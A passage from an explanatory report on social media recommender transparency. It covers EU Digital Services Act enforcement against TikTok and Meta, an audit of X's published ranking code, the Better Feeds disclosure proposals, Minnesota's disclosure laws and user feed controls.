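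| 40(3) | Explain the recommender's design and logic to regulators who ask | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| 40(4) | Give vetted researchers the non-public data they need to study systemic risks | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear |

Platforms have disclosed little about their weights under Article 27. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) compared the platforms' disclosures and found that they mostly list the signals their systems use. Only TikTok and Snap said anything about which signals count most, and both named engagement. No platform gave the metrics it uses to judge its recommender or the relative weights of its predictions, such as how much a comment counts compared with a like.

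Article 38 lets people leave the personalised feed but does not give them an explanation of how it works. A Dutch court had to enforce even that right, requiring Meta to make its non-profiled feed easy to reach and to keep it on once a user has chosen it, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. The court called Meta's practice of switching people back to the personalised feed a "dark pattern", a design that steers users against their wishes.

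Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act could open the outer loop the most. It doesn't mention source code, but it doesn't rule out requests for it either, and the same argument could cover weights and experiment records. A researcher would have to show that the material is necessary for studying a systemic risk. Enforcement has so far dealt with simpler kinds of access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

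### The Commission's cases and the American trials

Articles 34 and 35 require a platform to assess its own risks, and the Commission can object to the assessment. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

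Economx's *Veszélyben a TikTok Európában?* lists indicators that the European Commission said TikTok had disregarded, including minors' use of the app at night and how often people open it. *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the Commission made a similar complaint about Meta in July. Meta replied that the findings ignored its protections for teenagers, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap daily use at 15 minutes.

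Platforms already collect these numbers, but they may interpret them differently from the Commission. Facebook treated a fall in sessions as a reason to reject a change, while the Commission sees opening an app frequently as a possible sign of compulsive use. A risk assessment that reused a company's launch metrics unchanged could therefore count possible compulsive use as a success.

On 6 November the European Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's ranking itself. The more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more videos like it TikTok recommends, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials told reporters that this was the first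 time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems.

The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as an indicator, rely more on what users say they want and test its algorithm regularly, according to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). If TikTok followed the first suggestion only by removing predicted viewing time from its value model, its other models could still use long views to predict that someone is likely to share similar videos. A stricter change would also remove past viewing from those models' inputs.

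All three findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine each company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. As the Commission and reporters describe them, the findings rest on product design, usage data and risk assessments rather than on particular teams' engagement targets.

Such targets are more likely to become public in American trials, as documents about engagement did in the Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube. Duffy reports that two US juries found in 2026 that Meta had intentionally addicted and harmed young users. Juries generally don't explain their verdicts, so it is hard to tell how much any one document mattered. In September TikTok settled with Alabama before trial, agreeing to pay at least $100 million and restrict teenagers' use, so no jury weighed its internal documents in that case.

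Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from being treated as the publisher of what users post, so evidence about ranking decisions could matter more in future American cases. Bekavac and Mayer argue that evidence of a platform's own choices, such as its weights or a boost for paying accounts, can help show that a harm came from the platform's design and not just from someone's post.

### Reading X's code backwards

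A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had inspected source code, and that one didn't examine a recommender. Bekavac and Mayer used X's September 2025 code release to find out how much an outsider can learn from source code. The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in order.

The researchers started from the finished timeline that the user sees and worked backwards. They first listed the components that X had described as active or new, and checked that the current feed can reach the code for each one. They then followed each signal upstream until they found its source in the repository or reached something X hadn't released, which they call a dead end.

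They sorted the components into four classes:

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The rule that removes posts more than 48 hours old |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the numbers in use | The multiplier for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| III. Interface only | A request to an outside model and the kind of answer it returns | Labels from X's language model, Grok |
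| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

When X decides whether to show a paying subscriber's reply to someone who doesn't follow the author, it first applies the 48-hour rule, which is in class I. An outside model, in class III, then predicts 15 actions, and X combines the predictions using weights that the release doesn't contain. If X uses the default multipliers, which are in class II, it multiplies the result by 0.75 because the reader doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 56% of the original score.

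The researchers found 13 dead ends, including both ranking models, the instructions and definitions behind Grok's labels, the process that selects evergreen posts, and the switches that turn whole components on or off.

An auditor also can't learn the 30 ranking weights from the public code. It sets them all to zero, which would give every post a score of zero, and X loads the real values when the system runs. The code allows 22 of the weights to take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so an auditor can't tell whether X rewards or penalises the actions they apply to.

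Checking which code the feed can reach also kept the researchers from mistakenly reporting 36 settings as dead ends in the current system. Old code that X left in the repository refers to these settings, which include 17 engagement weights from 2023, but the release no longer defines them.

They also found that the 2025 code no longer has the explicit multiplier that boosted paying subscribers in 2023, but the ranking model still receives the author's verification status as an input. Any advantage would now be in the model's learned parameters, so a list of weights wouldn't reveal it. Measuring it would require running the model on matched posts with the verification status switched on and off.

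### What the later releases added

In January 2026 X began publishing a rewritten system in another repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, institute researcher Gregor Wiedemann pointed out that a system without hand-written rules can still learn biases from users' reactions.

In its August release, X filled the largest gap by publishing the weights, along with filters and details of the model's configuration. X says outsiders can run the ranker themselves. It also let outside recommender specialists review the code before publication, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

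X withheld from the release the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers and other bad actors could use them to avoid detection. In a pilot, X now lets some users see the results of such judgements about their own posts by downloading the labels that might limit their reach. The pilot covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and posted at least ten times in the previous month.

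Outsiders can't learn how X's live model treats verified authors by training a ranker on X's synthetic data. They also still can't confirm that the live system matches the published code.

X's releases have revealed much more about the value model than about the outer loop. Outsiders can now see when each published weight changed, but not which versions X tested, what happened to users, or which metric X used to decide.

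### The "Better Feeds" proposals

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects research with technology policy, asked a group of experts how regulation could affect those decisions. The group included Arvind Narayanan, Jonathan Stray, Jeff Allen and Ravi Iyer. They rejected a general switch to chronological feeds, partly because such feeds reward people for posting constantly.

Moehring and colleagues instead propose that platforms publish the data and weights in their recommenders, the metrics they use for long-term value to users, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that build the recommenders. The team metrics would be new to outsiders, and only they would reveal when a company says it values satisfaction but rewards a team for time spent.

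The group defines long-term value by what people want when they think ahead. Platforms would need evidence of this from settings, surveys or predictions based on them, and clicks alone wouldn't be enough. By default, minors would get a recommender designed for long-term value, or a non-personalised one if the platform knows too little about what benefits them.

Platforms would also have to keep a holdout group at all times, with each holdout lasting at least 12 months so that slow effects have time to appear. They would publish the combined results, and an independent auditor would check them.

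The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), introduced in March, would make much of this law. Platforms would sort their weights into four groups by how much each contributes to the ranking, without publishing exact numbers. Every year they would disclose their recommender teams' objectives and performance metrics. Users could claim at least $5,000 per violation.

Disclosing only four broad groups would reveal less than X already publishes. A platform could cut its reply weight by as much as X did without changing its disclosure, as long as replies stayed in the top group.

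Combined holdout results can hide harmful changes. Suppose a platform launches 20 changes in a year. One lowers satisfaction by 0.5%, and each of the others raises it by 0.05%. If the effects are additive, the holdout comparison shows a gain of 0.45%, and nobody outside the company learns about the harmful change.

A platform could also exploit the choice of metric. It might ask people whether they expect to come back for similar posts, and argue that this measures long-term value. Because the answers predict retention, the company could meet a duty to serve users' stated wishes while still aiming mainly at return visits. An auditor who checked only the experiment and the arithmetic wouldn't object.

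### What Minnesota already requires

In 2024, Minnesota passed a narrower disclosure law that covers social media platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in the state (Minnesota Statutes, *Scope; Exclusions*, 2026). A former Facebook researcher who helped design the law, and who had worked on dozens of internal reports about the news feed, argued that sharing internal data is particularly valuable (The Boston Globe, *Surgeon General wants social media limits*, 2024).

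The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 111--H.F.No. 4138*, which amended the law in 2026, reproduces the full list of duties. Platforms must explain how they assess users' stated preferences and the quality of posts, and how much weight those assessments get relative to other signals. They must publish figures for time spent and other activity at several points in the distribution of users, up to the most active 0.1%. They must also report how many notifications people get between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m.

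The most important duty for the outer loop is to describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users, a threshold that nearly every launch test meets. For each version tested, the platform must report how it changed users' viewing of posts that they rate high or low in quality, that match or conflict with their stated preferences, or that break the platform's rules.

This goes further than the DSA's public disclosures, but it leaves out factors that often decide a launch. For example, a report on Facebook's 2020 tests wouldn't have had to include sessions or the team's targets.

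The number of experiments could also overwhelm readers, who would face the same false alarms as a company's own reviewers. Readers would need sample sizes and margins of error to judge which results to trust.

Most other state laws on feeds take a different approach. California and New York limit the use of minors' personal data for recommendations. Minnesota's 2026 act also bars platforms from showing children 15 or younger feeds based on their personal information, though it still allows posts from accounts the child follows.

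### Objections to disclosure

Publishing weights may help people manipulate the ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that platforms can detect manipulation and make their algorithms harder to exploit. Secrecy hasn't prevented manipulation, since people were posting full-stop comments on Facebook while its weights were confidential. The objection is stronger for spam filters, because someone who knows the exact threshold can stay just below it.

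Companies also regard weights and experiment settings as trade secrets. Bekavac and Mayer accept that this limits what any platform will publish, but note that outsiders can't tell whether a particular omission is justified. Giving vetted researchers confidential access would keep the details from competitors. X has published its weights and stayed in business, though that is weak evidence of how much publishing would harm another company.

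A third difficulty is that published weights go out of date. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited received only two substantive updates after its first release. They recommend publishing each version as it goes live, together with the settings for A/B tests.

Frequent updates wouldn't help for platforms that have no fixed list of weights, such as Pinterest, which sets weights for each request, or YouTube, which uses a learned formula. The Minnesota bill may not cover either system, because it defines a weight as a numeric setting that controls the recommender "at a high level" across its users. Outsiders would learn more about these platforms from the reward, the limits on other metrics and the team's targets, which probably change less often.

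The hardest objection in the United States is constitutional. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued Minnesota over its disclosure rules on 30 June 2025, the day before they took effect. It argues that the law "weaponizes transparency to compel speech", according to MLex's *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law* (2025). A federal appeals court had already found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report their policies on categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

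Other rulings leave more room for regulation. In late 2024 a federal judge allowed California's limits on algorithmic feeds for minors to take effect. As Moehring and colleagues explain, the judge distinguished parts of an algorithm that express a point of view, such as moderation decisions, from functional parts, such as optimising for time spent. By that reasoning, requiring a platform to publish a team's watch-time target might be easier to defend than requiring it to explain how it judges quality. But the case concerned limits on feeds, not disclosure, and the experts don't promise that courts would uphold their proposals.

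### Letting users change their own ranking

Another approach gives users some control over the ranking without opening the company's decisions to outsiders. TikTok has sliders for showing more or less of a topic, and Instagram lets people add and remove topics for Reels. Meta has tested a feature on Threads that accepts written requests such as "less celebrity gossip", and YouTube has tried something similar. Bluesky goes further by letting people choose among feeds built by independent developers.

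Moehring and colleagues consider stated preferences the best evidence of long-term value where they exist, but say that typically only a fraction of users adopt the controls for stating them. Picking a feed takes much less effort than maintaining a list of topics, and such simple choices can attract more people. About a quarter of participants in the 2023 experiment on X's feeds were already using the chronological feed instead of the default, though people who join such a study may not be typical.

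Tech and Social Cohesion disputes the idea that users won't bother to say what they want. It cites *CTRL-Rec* (2025), in which people who typed requests reported more satisfaction and control than people who had only menus or sliders. This is evidence that written requests work better for those who use them, but it doesn't show how many people would write one unless a researcher asked.

The default settings are important because few people use the controls. If 5% of people use a control that improves their feed by 10%, the average improvement is 0.5%. A default that improved everyone's feed by 1% would double that average.

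Controls also fail when the ranking overrides them. A 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation describes a Facebook user with health anxiety who kept getting distressing medical content after asking more than 100 times to see less of it. The Commission found that TikTok's "not interested" button may not be enough to change a feed. In a weighted sum like X's, high enough predictions of likes and replies can outweigh a prediction trained partly on clicks of such a button. The Minnesota bill would require platforms to take all reasonable steps to make their recommendations match what users have asked for.
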